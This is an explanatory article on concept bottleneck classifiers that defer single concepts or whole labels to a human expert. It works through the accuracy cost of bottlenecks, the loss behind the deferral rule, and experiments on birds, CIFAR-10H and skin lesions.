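# Accuracy and interpretability in concept bottleneck models that defer only when needed

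## What does a concept bottleneck cost in accuracy, and why might deferral help?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two stages. It first uses an image or other input to predict the values of a fixed list of concepts, which are attributes that people can check, such as "has a hooked bill". It then computes its label from those values alone, so a person can see which concepts produced a decision and correct one that is wrong. However, a neural network that predicts the label directly from the input is often more accurate. Some recent concept bottleneck models defer single concepts, or the whole decision, to a person when the person is more likely to be right. Whether this can recover the lost accuracy depends on where the loss arises.

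### The two stages, on a skin lesion

Dermatologists judge a pigmented skin lesion from a short list of signs visible under magnification. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses seven signs, all with expert labels: pigment network, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures and regression structures. In a concept bottleneck model for melanoma, a concept predictor g, usually a large neural network, would turn the image x into seven values, ĉ = g(x). A label predictor f, often just a weighted sum, would then turn those values into a label, ŷ = f(ĉ).

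Suppose that f gives two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil and vascular structures, gives one point for each of the other signs, and labels a lesion "melanoma" if it scores at least three points. For one lesion, g detects only an atypical network, so f returns two points and "benign". A dermatologist who looks at the same image sees a faint veil and changes that value to "present", and f now returns four points and "melanoma". Such a correction is called an intervention. It needs no retraining, and it takes full effect because f receives only the concept values, not the image itself.

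Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Classifiers of this kind had existed since about 2009, but end-to-end networks had overtaken them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and trained that layer to match concept labels. They tested this on knee x-rays and bird photographs. For the x-rays, the model uses ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, to predict a grade of arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each annotated for 312 visual attributes. Most later work uses Koh and colleagues' reduced set of 112 concepts, in which every image of a species has the same concept values, set by majority vote.

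On the x-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted values with the true ones cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, so this is the improvement that a person who makes no mistakes could achieve.

Koh and colleagues also compared three ways of training the two stages, and the choice matters for everything that follows.

- Independent training fits f to the true concept values and g to the concept labels, and joins the two only at test time.
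- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs, so that f can adapt to g's habitual errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + α Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where α sets how much the concepts count against the label. With α near zero the result is an ordinary network; a very large α approaches sequential training.

On CUB, the error rates were 24.0% for independent, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint training, against 17.5% for the unrestricted network. Joint training's advantage may not hold when someone intervenes on the concepts. It lets the concept values drift towards whatever helps predict the label, which can cause leakage (values that carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean). In an x-ray model with α = 0.01, substituting the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. Independent training did best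 when all ten values were true, because f had been trained on true values. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) uses independent training for its main experiments, partly to avoid leakage.

### Wrong concepts and missing concepts

A bottleneck loses accuracy in two main ways, one of which is that g gets concepts wrong. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, a modern image network reached a mean AUC of 0.849 for the seven skin signs. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random lesion with the sign above a random lesion without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At 0.849, the network routinely misses veils that are present and detects streaks that are not.

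The other is that the concepts are incomplete, so even their true values do not determine the label. Two lesions can show the same seven signs although one is a melanoma and the other a harmless mole. The label predictor must give both the same answer, so it will get one wrong however well g predicts the concepts. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) state the formal requirement that the label y be independent of the input x given the concepts c. When this fails, accuracy is limited even with perfect concepts. The best label predictor chooses the most common label for each combination of concept values, which gives an accuracy of E[max_y P(y | c)]. If a hundred lesions share one combination and seventy are benign, it will misclassify the other thirty.

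These errors call for different kinds of deferral. If a dermatologist supplies the correct value for the veil, that fixes a concept error, and the model still computes the label from concepts people can inspect. But if the dermatologist supplied all seven signs for the hundred lesions above, all thirty errors would remain. Only deferring the label can help there, because the dermatologist can use the image itself and perhaps the patient's history. Deferring the label would also avoid a concept error, but the dermatologist would then make the whole decision when only one value needed correcting.

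Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, come close to isolating the effect of incompleteness. They collected 20,411 skin records annotated for 48 clinical signs and trained a classifier to assign one of nine disease groups from the annotated signs alone. It reached an AUC of 0.856, while the same kind of classifier reached 0.891 on features from an image network. The first classifier used the annotations directly, without a concept predictor, so g's mistakes cannot explain the difference. Errors in the annotations may explain some of it, because a language model extracted many of them from captions, where an unmentioned sign is easily mistaken for an absent one. To find a ceiling, they also scored a model on the same cases they had fitted it to. It reached only 0.940, as one would expect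 if some records with different diagnoses have identical signs.

### How large the gap is

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained plain concept bottleneck models and an unrestricted network on three image datasets: CUB, AwA2 (animals) and aPY (mostly everyday objects). The ranges below cover the different ways they trained the plain models.

| Dataset | Unrestricted network | Plain concept bottleneck models | Gap in points |
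|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.9% | 63.9–70.8% | 21–28 |
| AwA2 | 89.3% | 83.6–87.6% | 2–6 |
| aPY | 86.6% | 79.2–79.7% | about 7 |

More elaborate variants are more accurate. A penalty on surplus information in the concepts raised the best model's accuracy on CUB to 77.8%. On aPY, a version that predicts a distribution for each concept reached 86.3%, practically matching the unrestricted network. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives similar figures for the plain models on CUB's official split, 69.9% with sequential training and 70.4% with independent training.

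The CUB gap is still suspect, because in 2020 Koh and colleagues measured a gap of only 2 to 7 points on the same dataset. Their bottlenecks were more accurate than Galliamov and colleagues' plain ones, and their unrestricted network was less accurate than theirs, so much of the difference between the two gaps must come from the networks and training recipes. Concept accuracy is nearly the same in both papers, at about 96 to 97%. At 95.6% accuracy, an average of about five of the 112 concept values are wrong for each photograph.

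Whether CUB's concepts are complete depends on which concept labels are used. With the per-species values, each species has its own pattern, so a perfect concept predictor would identify the species of every bird. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, therefore treat CUB as complete. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined what annotators had marked in each photograph. Those marks agree with the per-species values on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, because legs are hidden, males and females differ, and annotators make mistakes. The best classifier given the true per-image marks identified the species only 37.5% of the time.

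Saralajew and colleagues do not call this a strict ceiling, since a single crowd worker annotated each image. But a model at 70% is plainly using more than the visible concepts express, and the published gap probably understates what a strictly faithful bottleneck would cost on CUB. It also changes what a deferred concept means. A person who fills in the colour of a leg that the photograph does not show can only get it from knowing the species, and has then all but supplied the label. (Koh and colleagues avoided this in their interventions by replacing only visible concepts.)

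### Is the trade-off real?

Knab and colleagues regard some tension between accuracy and interpretability as inherent. If the concepts leave out something the task needs, accuracy must fall. Adding concepts or using a more complex label predictor can recover it, but makes the model harder for people to understand. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) found that, as expected, accuracy rose in every method it compared as more concepts contributed to each decision.

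The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known critic of the idea that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She argues that a carefully built interpretable model can often match the accuracy of a black box, especially when the input features are already meaningful, and that it is a mistake to assume in advance that interpretability will reduce accuracy.

Several results support her. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bottlenecks had a slightly lower error than the unrestricted network (0.418 against 0.441), and a sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the data to equal it. When they pasted the birds onto backgrounds that misled at test time, the unrestricted network erred on 62.7% of images and the bottlenecks on 48 to 50%. Their explanation for the x-rays is partly mathematical. In a simple linear setting with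 k concepts and d input dimensions, as the training set grows, the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck relative to that of a direct model is at most

((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise in the concepts and in the label. With ten concepts, a thousand input dimensions and concepts a tenth as noisy as the label, the bound is 0.1. Few, clean concepts act as extra teaching. The setting assumes, however, that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so it has nothing to offer where they are incomplete.

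Newer methods search for better concepts instead of accepting a given list. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose concepts and determine their values, within a statistical procedure that tracks uncertainty. They report beating black boxes "in certain settings", and the 2024 version of the paper gives the typical number of concepts as no more than 20. *AnyBottle* (2026) trains a bottleneck to imitate a black box, and the bottleneck matches the black box's accuracy on most of six image datasets. It comes within two points on the skin dataset ISIC-7, where the black box itself was weak, and beats the black box on a flower dataset.

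These cases show that a bottleneck does not always reduce accuracy, but they do not refute the narrower claim that an incomplete set of concepts reduces it. An unrestricted network could in principle compute anything that a bottleneck computes, so when the bottleneck is more accurate, it is because training data are limited or because the test images differ from the training images.

Other researchers have tried to overcome this accuracy limit by letting the model use information beyond the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a family of models that predict the label from the concepts and something else computed from the input. This raises accuracy, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that part of the prediction then no longer rests on anything a person can read. In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga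 and colleagues introduced an influential compromise, concept embedding models, which give each concept one vector for "present" and one for "absent" and mix them according to the predicted probability. They reported accuracy equal to or better than that of ordinary networks. However, Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct such a model's predictions from the concept scores it displays, because the vectors hold further information about the class. With deferral, a person supplies the missing information, so the way the model gets from concepts to label can stay the same.

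### Deferring, abstaining and keeping count

A model abstains when it declines to answer because its confidence is low. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which studies abstention in language models, gives every abstention the same fixed reward. Learning to defer also accounts for the person who will answer instead. It trains the predictor and the hand-over rule together, using examples of that expert's answers. The difference matters when the model and the expert are weak on the same cases. Suppose the model is right on about 70% of pale lesions and the dermatologist on about 60%. An abstention rule that requires 80% confidence would hand all of them over and lose about ten correct answers in every hundred, while a well-trained deferral rule would leave these cases to the model.

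Measuring accuracy then requires keeping track of which predictions come from the model and which from the human. For example, a model might assess ten lesions with seven signs each, or seventy concept values in all. It predicts 63 of the values and defers the other seven to a dermatologist. It then labels seven of the lesions, six correctly, and defers the other three to the dermatologist, who labels two correctly.

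| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | share of cases whose label the model gives itself | 7/10 = 70% |
| Concept coverage | average share of concept values the model predicts itself | 63/70 = 90% |
| Selective accuracy | accuracy on the cases the model labels itself | 6/7 ≈ 86% |
| System accuracy | accuracy on all cases, whoever answers | (6 + 2)/10 = 80% |

The task deferral rate is one minus task coverage, here 30%. Suppose the model alone would have got seven of the ten right, including one of the three it deferred. Deferral then raised system accuracy from 70% to 80%. If the dermatologist had missed all three, system accuracy would have dropped to 60% while selective accuracy would still be 86%, so selective accuracy is a poor guide to whether deferral helped.

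Pugnana and colleagues report system accuracy together with both kinds of coverage, and one of their experiments compares deferring concepts with deferring labels. It uses CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with human labels, and 16 concepts too broad to distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for deferring, a model that could defer only concepts reached a system accuracy of 90.7%, and one that could defer only labels reached 91.9%. A model that could defer both reached 98.4% while still predicting about 82% of the labels itself. With a high penalty, accuracy fell to 82.9%, roughly that of a plain concept bottleneck model.

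The result fits the idea that the remedies address different problems, but it is unclear which human answers were assumed to be perfect. The paper's text treats people as infallible on the concepts, while the results caption treats them as infallible on the labels. The model's design may explain why label-only deferral falls short. The label stage receives only concept values, which it uses both to choose a label and to decide whether to defer. If g mistakes a truck for something with legs, those values can look like an ordinary animal's, so nothing in them triggers deferral.

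## How does a model learn when deferral is needed?

A deferring concept bottleneck model decides separately for each concept and for the label whether to predict or defer. Each has its own predictor, a small neural network with one output for each possible value and one for deferring. For the blue-whitish veil, the outputs are "absent", "present" and "defer", and the model picks the one with the highest score. Learning to defer requires a person's answers as well as the true values, so Pugnana and colleagues train every predictor on both.

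### From the image to the label

Suppose a lesion's image goes through seven such concept predictors. Six return a value, and the one for the veil returns "defer". A dermatologist looks at the image and reports a veil. The model records the veil as "present" and keeps the other six values, even if the dermatologist would have disagreed with one. The label predictor then uses all seven values to compute scores for "benign", "melanoma" and "defer". If "defer" scores highest, the dermatologist makes the diagnosis.

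In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, a person who wants to intervene must first notice that a concept value is wrong. A model that defers selects the values for a person to provide, which is helpful when there are 112 of them. The person's answer then replaces the model's own estimate.

The questions about concepts come before the label predictor has run, so the dermatologist may report on the veil and then have to diagnose the lesion anyway. The model never compares the burden of the two requests.

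### The ideal rule

Take one variable, either a concept or the label. Let v be its true value, m the model's output, h the person's answer and ⊥ the output "defer". Pugnana and colleagues define the loss for this variable as

1{m ≠ ⊥} · 1{m ≠ v} + 1{m = ⊥} · (λ + 1{h ≠ v}),

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A wrong prediction costs 1 and a correct one costs nothing. A deferral costs λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The loss for the whole model is the sum over all concepts and the label.

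The best choice for any input follows from comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability of the most likely value and a the probability that the expert answers correctly. Predicting the most likely value costs 1 − p on average, and deferring costs λ + (1 − a). Deferring is cheaper when λ + 1 − a < 1 − p, which rearranges to

a − λ > p.

The model should therefore defer when the expert's chance of being right, minus the deferral cost, exceeds the model's highest class probability. Suppose p is 0.70 and a is 0.90. At λ = 0.10, the expected loss is 0.30 for predicting and 0.20 for deferring, so the model should defer. At λ = 0.25, the expected loss for deferring rises to 0.35, so the model should predict. The two losses are equal at λ = 0.20, the expert's advantage in accuracy.

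*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proved the rule for λ = 0, and *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) states it with a cost. For abstention, where handing a case over has a fixed cost c, the rule reduces to a confidence threshold, and the model abstains when p falls below 1 − c.

The same λ has different effects on concepts and labels. For a binary concept, p is always at least 0.5, so once λ reaches 0.5, deferral is not worthwhile even if the expert is always right. For a label with 200 possible species, p can be far below 0.5, so deferral can still be worthwhile at a much higher λ.

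### Why not just compare two confidence scores?

The rule needs p and a, but the model has neither. An obvious approach is to train a classifier as usual, train another network to predict when the expert will be right, and defer whenever the expert's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. This would work with unlimited data and flexible enough networks.

Mozannar and Sontag show how training the classifier alone can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the data fall into two groups and the classifier can only draw a straight line. No straight line can separate the classes in the larger group, but the expert labels that group perfectly. Training the classifier alone minimizes its average error over both groups, and the resulting line separates the classes in neither. If training took the expert into account, the classifier could ignore the larger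 group, separate the classes in the smaller one, and defer the rest to the expert. This is the main argument for training the predictor and the deferral rule together.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018 with a loss that covers both the classifier and the expert. Mozannar and Sontag objected that this loss does not let the classifier adapt to the expert, requires an estimate of the expert's uncertainty, and does not necessarily produce the ideal rule when minimised. They proposed treating "defer" as one more class, which adds a single output to an ordinary network. Pugnana and colleagues apply that idea to every concept as well as to the label.

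### A loss that training can minimise

The loss above counts mistakes, so it jumps between values as the network's weights change, and standard training methods cannot follow it. Training uses a smooth substitute instead. In the version easiest to analyse, a softmax turns a predictor's scores into positive shares that add up to one. Write s_k for the share of value k and s_⊥ for the share of "defer". Pugnana and colleagues' penalised loss for one variable is then

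−log s_v − (1 − λ) · 1{h = v} · log s_⊥ − λ · 1{h ≠ v} · Σₖ log s_k.

The expression −log s is near zero when the share s is near one and grows as s shrinks, so minimizing each term raises some share.

- The prediction term, −log s_v, raises the share of the true value. It is the ordinary loss for training a classifier.
- The deferral term raises the share of "defer" on examples that the person answered correctly. A higher λ weakens it.
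- The expert-error term applies when the person was wrong. It raises the shares of all the ordinary values, right or wrong, at the expense of "defer".

When λ = 0, the expert-error term vanishes and the deferral term has full weight, which leaves Mozannar and Sontag's loss. Liu and colleagues present the penalised form for a single variable as an existing formula, so the new step is to sum it over a bottleneck's concepts and label.

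To find what this loss teaches, fix one input and average over the true value and the person's answer. Each share then has a weight. For an ordinary value k with probability p_k, the weight is p_k + λ(1 − a), because the prediction term contributes p_k and the person is wrong with probability 1 − a. For "defer", the weight is (1 − λ)a. The average loss is minus the sum of each weight times the logarithm of its share. Setting its derivatives to zero gives shares proportional to the weights, so the minimiser picks the output with the largest weight. It defers when

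(1 − λ)a > p + λ(1 − a).

Multiplying out gives a − λa > p + λ − λa. The λa terms cancel, leaving a − λ > p, which is the ideal rule. The weights below are for a veil with a 0.70 chance of being present and an expert with a 0.90 chance of being right.

| λ | "Present" | "Absent" | "Defer" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.900 | Defer |
| 0.10 | 0.710 | 0.310 | 0.810 | Defer |
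| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.325 | 0.675 | "Present" |

The derivation also shows why the expert-error term is needed. Without it, the model would defer when (1 − λ)a > p, so λ would discourage deferral less when the expert is less accurate. For a model with p = 0.45 and an expert with a = 0.60, deferral should stop when λ reaches 0.15, but without this term it would continue until λ reaches 0.25.

Pugnana and colleagues also present the λ = 0 loss as the maximum-likelihood solution of a probabilistic model, but this claim looks too strong. Their preprint's proof replaces log(s_v + s_⊥) with log s_v + log s_⊥ and justifies the step only with an inequality, although the two expressions can have different maxima. If the expert is always right but the true value is uncertain, giving "defer" a share of 1 maximises the likelihood, whereas giving it a share of one half minimises the loss. The derivation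 of the deferral rule does not depend on this claim.

### Too much deferral, and a blurred classifier

Without a penalty for deferring, even the ideal rule leads to a great deal of deferral, because the model should defer whenever the expert is more accurate by any margin. If a dermatologist is right on 91% of some group of lesions and the model on 90%, the dermatologist has to examine a hundred lesions to gain one correct answer. If the expert is always right in the training data, a equals 1 for every input, and predicting is never better than deferring.

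Training can make this worse. The deferral term rewards the same output on every example that the person got right, whatever the species, while the prediction term must train the network to distinguish 200 species. If the expert is right 90% of the time, a network that had learned only how common each output is would give "defer" a share of 0.47 and each species about 0.003, so it would defer on every bird. Pugnana and colleagues, citing later work by Mozannar and others, expect that when the human is much better than the classifier, the cost-free loss will leave the classifier undertrained and deferring almost always.

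*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) found undertraining in the opposite case, where the cost is above zero. The researchers trained a small image network that could defer to a larger one on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. As the fixed cost rose, the small network's accuracy fell even on its own training images. They traced this to the loss, which rewards wrong classes along with the right one when the cost is positive. In the penalised loss, the expert-error term has this effect.

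The findings are compatible, because one concerns how often the model defers and the other how well it can tell the classes apart. Liu and colleagues' analysis shows how large the second effect can be. The lead of the most likely value over any other shrinks by a factor of

1 + (1 − λ)a + Kλ(1 − a),

where K is the number of ordinary values. Suppose λ is 0.25, the expert is right 60% of the time, and the most likely value leads by 0.40. With two values, the lead shrinks to 0.24. With 200 it shrinks to 0.02, which is easy to miss in a finite training set. The problem is therefore minor for yes-or-no concepts but potentially serious for a label with many classes, unless the expert is nearly perfect. Liu and colleagues' remedy is to reward only the ordinary value that currently scores highest, instead of all of them. Pugnana and colleagues tried this on synthetic data and saw no noteworthy difference,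 as the formula would suggest for concepts with two values.

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the problem by training without a deferral cost. They estimate p and a, and add λ only when comparing them, so one trained model can serve every deferral cost. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) also set the deferral rate after training, by moving a threshold. Pugnana and colleagues instead train a new model for each λ, so a clinic that lost a dermatologist and wanted fewer deferrals would have to retrain its model.

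### What the consistency theorem proves

A substitute loss is consistent if whatever minimises it also minimises the original loss. Pugnana and colleagues prove this for their whole model: minimising the sum of the substitute losses also minimises the sum of the mistake-counting losses. Most of the work had been done for single variables by Mozannar and Sontag and in later papers. (The appendix says that the penalised loss reduces to Mozannar and Sontag's when λ = 1, but this must be a slip for λ = 0, since λ = 1 would delete the deferral term.)

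The new part of the proof uses the fact that a sum can be minimised term by term when each term depends on its own parameters. The veil predictor's weights affect only the veil's loss, so the best weights for the veil remain best when the losses for streaks, pigmentation and the diagnosis are added.

The theorem therefore has two practical requirements. The label's loss must not change the concept predictors, which rules out joint training, and the predictors must not share parameters. If the veil and streak predictors shared a layer, a change that helped one might harm the other, and the best compromise could leave both with the wrong deferral rule. The proof does not rule this out when predictors share parameters.

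Using entirely separate networks for 112 concepts would be wasteful, since they would all need to extract similar features from the image. Pugnana and colleagues instead train one encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, to predict either the concepts or the label. They then freeze it, remove its output layers, and train a separate three-layer network for each concept on the fixed features. Because the encoder is frozen, the concept predictors share no trainable parameters. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) freezes an entire existing predictor and trains only the deferral rule, also with a consistent loss.

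Freezing the encoder satisfies the theorem but doesn't guarantee good features. For CUB, Pugnana and colleagues trained the encoder to recognise species. This training does little to make it record whether a bird's legs are hidden, though a predictor for leg colour might need that information to judge whether a person could do better. The species label also influences the concept predictors through the features, even though the later training stage keeps the two apart. And because the encoder never receives the person's answers, only the small networks on top can specialise in the cases where people are weak, as in Mozannar and Sontag's example.

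Independent training may also reduce accuracy. Pugnana and colleagues call the loss slight, citing Koh and colleagues, but on CUB it was about four points, which is noticeable for a model meant to recover accuracy. When Pugnana and colleagues compared both ways of training on synthetic data, with infallible experts and λ = 0.10, each reached a system accuracy of about 98%. They did not report this comparison for CUB, so it is unclear how much accuracy a deferring model loses there when trained independently.

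### From the ideal rule to a trained model

Consistency describes the best possible solution with unlimited data and sufficiently flexible networks, and a trained model can be far from it. Two losses with the same ideal rule can also behave differently. Pugnana and colleagues show this in an appendix, using a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples with yes-or-no concepts. At λ = 0.5, no such concept is worth deferring, even to an infallible expert. Models trained with the softmax loss analysed above still deferred about 17% of concept values, while models trained with an asymmetric softmax, which scores deferral separately from the ordinary values, deferred none. Pugnana and colleagues use the asymmetric version in their main experiments.

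The guarantee is also limited because it covers each predictor separately, on the inputs it was trained on. With independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept values, but in use it receives a mixture of predicted values and a person's answers. Suppose that 92% of lesions with a certain pattern of signs are benign, and that the dermatologist would be right on 95% of them. At λ = 0.10, the label predictor should answer "benign" itself, since 0.92 is more than 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. But suppose the veil predictor misses many veils, so that some melanomas appear to have the same pattern, and only 75% of the lesions that reach the label predictor with it are benign. If the dermatologist's accuracy is unchanged, deferring would be better, since 0.85 is more than 0.75. The label predictor would still answer "benign", because it relies on the 92% from its training. It has learned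 to defer when the true concepts leave the diagnosis uncertain, but it hasn't learned when the concept predictors are likely to be wrong.

### What "needed" means

In the published abstract, Pugnana and colleagues write that the model achieves its results "by deferring only when needed", whereas the preprint had "at the cost of deferring more to humans". Both descriptions can be true, because need depends on λ. At λ = 0, deferral is needed even if the expert has only a slight advantage, but at a higher λ that advantage is not enough. "Needed" does not mean that the case itself is difficult or important.

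The model may predict in a difficult case and defer in an easier one. At λ = 0.10, if the model has a 55% chance of being right about a faint veil and the dermatologist has a 60% chance, the model predicts because the difference is less than λ. If the model has an 88% chance and the dermatologist has a 99% chance, the difference is greater than λ, so the model defers. The absence of a question therefore doesn't show that the model is confident.

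The loss also ignores how serious a mistake is. Missing a melanoma and calling a harmless mole a melanoma each count as one error, although the consequences for the patient are very different. Mozannar and Sontag's general framework allows mistakes to be weighted differently, but the loss for the deferring concept bottleneck model does not use this option. Each concept predictor also defers based only on whether its own value is likely to be wrong. It may defer on streaks when neither answer would change the diagnosis, and it may keep an uncertain prediction about a veil when the diagnosis depends on it. "Only when needed" therefore means when needed to get an individual value right, even if that doesn't improve the final decision.

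### The limits that the authors state

Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only a single expert, so the model can learn when to ask for help but not which expert to ask. They also use the same λ for concepts and labels, although they expect concepts to be easier for a person to correct. For example, a dermatologist can check for a veil in seconds, while a diagnosis may take a biopsy. Giving each variable its own λ looks easy, since the loss treats variables separately and the derivation of the rule would still work. They leave open how different values for concepts and labels would change the model's behaviour, and how to find a consistent loss for joint training.

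The assumption that concepts are independent is harder to fix. Pugnana (2025) describes the loss as consistent under this assumption in a summary of the work, *Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025*. Real concepts are often related. For example, a bird with a black back is more likely to have black wings. In the deferring concept bottleneck model, each predictor uses only the image, so a person's answer about the back doesn't change the predicted wing colour or the decision to ask about the wings. The person may have to answer both questions, at a cost of 2λ, even when one answer would have largely determined the other.

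## How does accuracy change with the rate of deferral?

System accuracy averages the model's answers and the expert's, weighted by how many cases each decides. If κ is task coverage, s is selective accuracy and e is the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases, then

system accuracy = κ·s + (1 − κ)·e.

For the ten lesions in the earlier example, this gives 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8. Changing the deferral rate usually changes all three quantities. When the model defers more, it keeps only its highest-confidence cases, so s tends to rise. The expert's accuracy e can rise or fall, depending on whether the extra cases are also hard for people.

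### What a perfect expert hides

If the expert never errs, e is 1 and the identity simplifies to 1 − κ(1 − s). The only errors are then the model's, and it makes fewer of them when it handles fewer cases. At zero coverage, system accuracy is 100% for any model. For example, a classifier that chooses between "benign" and "melanoma" by coin toss and passes a random 90% of lesions to a perfect dermatologist has a system accuracy of 95%.

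Random deferral is a fairer baseline. A model that is right on 83% of cases and defers a random 17% to a perfect expert reaches an accuracy of 1 − 0.83 × 0.17, or about 86%. If it deferred exactly the cases it would get wrong, it would reach 100% at the same coverage. A deferral rule's skill is how far it raises accuracy from 86% towards 100%.

The ideal rule (defer when a − λ > p) also determines how steeply accuracy falls as coverage grows. When λ rises slightly, the model starts to keep cases in which the expert's advantage is λ, and each one lowers the expected number of correct answers by λ. The graph of system accuracy against task coverage therefore has slope −λ, provided that the label predictor's inputs stay the same. The first labels that the model takes over from people reduce accuracy very little, and later ones reduce it more. With a perfect expert, accuracy peaks at zero coverage.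 With a fallible expert, it can peak at a higher coverage because the model is better than the expert on some cases.

### The synthetic experiment

Pugnana and colleagues first tested their model on a synthetic dataset called completeness, with experts who were always right about both concepts and labels. The table gives the results from their March 2025 preprint for the full model, which can defer on concepts and labels. The last column comes from setting e = 1 in the identity.

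| λ | Task coverage | Concept coverage | System accuracy | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | none |
| 0.05 | 30.1% | 8.2% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| 0.10 | 65.2% | 24.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| 0.15 | 83.3% | 35.9% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| 0.20 | 94.7% | 48.2% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| 0.25 | 98.7% | 64.3% | 86.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

Between λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.10, the model took over another 35% of the labels and system accuracy fell by less than two points, a slope of about −0.05, as expected under the ideal rule. Between 0.15 and 0.20, the model took over only another 11%, but accuracy fell by more than six points. That slope of −0.56 is roughly three times what label deferral alone can explain, probably because people also stopped supplying some of the concept values in this range and the model's replacements were more often wrong.

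At λ = 0.15 the full model was 12 points more accurate than at λ = 0.50, where it deferred nothing. Better concepts account for nearly eight of those points, since a version that could defer only concepts reached 90.7% at λ = 0.15 while deferring a similar share of concepts. Passing a random 17% of the labels to a perfect expert would add about a point and a half. The remaining gain of almost three points would then come from choosing well which labels to pass on. This split is rough because Pugnana and colleagues trained the models separately, and three points is only about six of the 200 test examples. Accuracy also differed by 1.6 points between λ = 0.45 and λ = 0.50, although the model deferred practically nothing at either value.

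A version that could defer only labels made more errors than the ideal rule allows. With a perfect expert and λ = 0.10, the model should keep a case only if its chance of being right is at least 90%, so at most 10% of its own labels should be wrong. It kept 83.1% of the cases and system accuracy was 88.0%, so about 14% of its own labels were wrong. Independent training would produce this kind of overconfidence, because the label predictor learned from true concept values but was then given predicted ones, about 16% of which were wrong. In the full model at the same λ, where people supplied three quarters of the concept values, only about 3% of the model's own labels were wrong.

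In the concept-only version at λ = 0, people supplied every concept value correctly, but the label predictor still reached only 90.9% accuracy. Either the concepts do not determine the label, despite the dataset's name, or the label predictor did not fully learn the connection from 800 training examples. To get beyond 91%, people have to supply some of the labels too.

### The experiment with concepts that are too broad

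In the CIFAR-10H experiment, the 16 concepts cannot separate a deer from a cat. Pugnana and colleagues held out 2,000 randomly chosen images for testing and averaged the results over three runs.

| Version | System accuracy at λ = 0 | System accuracy at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Defers concepts and labels | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| Defers labels only | 91.9% | |
| Defers concepts only | 90.7% | |
| Black box that can defer | 94.7% | 87.8% |

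The preprint's text describes the human answers in this experiment as perfect on the concepts, but the caption describes them as perfect on the labels. The text must be right. CIFAR-10H contains people's labels for each image but no human answers about concepts, so Pugnana and colleagues had to assume the concept answers. The caption for their bird experiment has the opposite mistake. The results also support the text. If people had been perfect on the labels, a model with no penalty for deferring should have deferred on every image and scored 100%, as on the synthetic data. Instead, the full model predicted 81.6% of the labels itself.

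That coverage puts a floor under the accuracy of the labels the model gave itself. From the identity,

0.984 = 0.816·s + 0.184·e.

Since e cannot exceed 1, s must be at least (0.984 − 0.184)/0.816, or about 0.980. Likewise, s cannot exceed 1, so people must have been right on at least 91.3% of the images they labelled.

The deferring model gets 98% of its own labels right, while the plain concept bottleneck model gets about 83% right on the same data. The 98% doesn't measure what the deferring model can do alone, because it excludes the images whose labels the model deferred, and people also supplied concept values for the images it kept.

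The model probably deferred nearly all of the concepts. When the concept answers are infallible and deferring carries no penalty, predicting a concept is never better than deferring it, and on the synthetic data the model deferred every one. The 16 concept values here depend only on an image's class, and cats and deer are the only classes that share the same values. If the model deferred every concept, the label predictor could therefore identify the other eight classes exactly but would have to guess between cats and deer. Since each class makes up about a tenth of the images, accuracy would be about 90%, close to the 90.7% that the concept-only version scored. If a second pair of classes had shared the same values, the maximum would have been about 80%.

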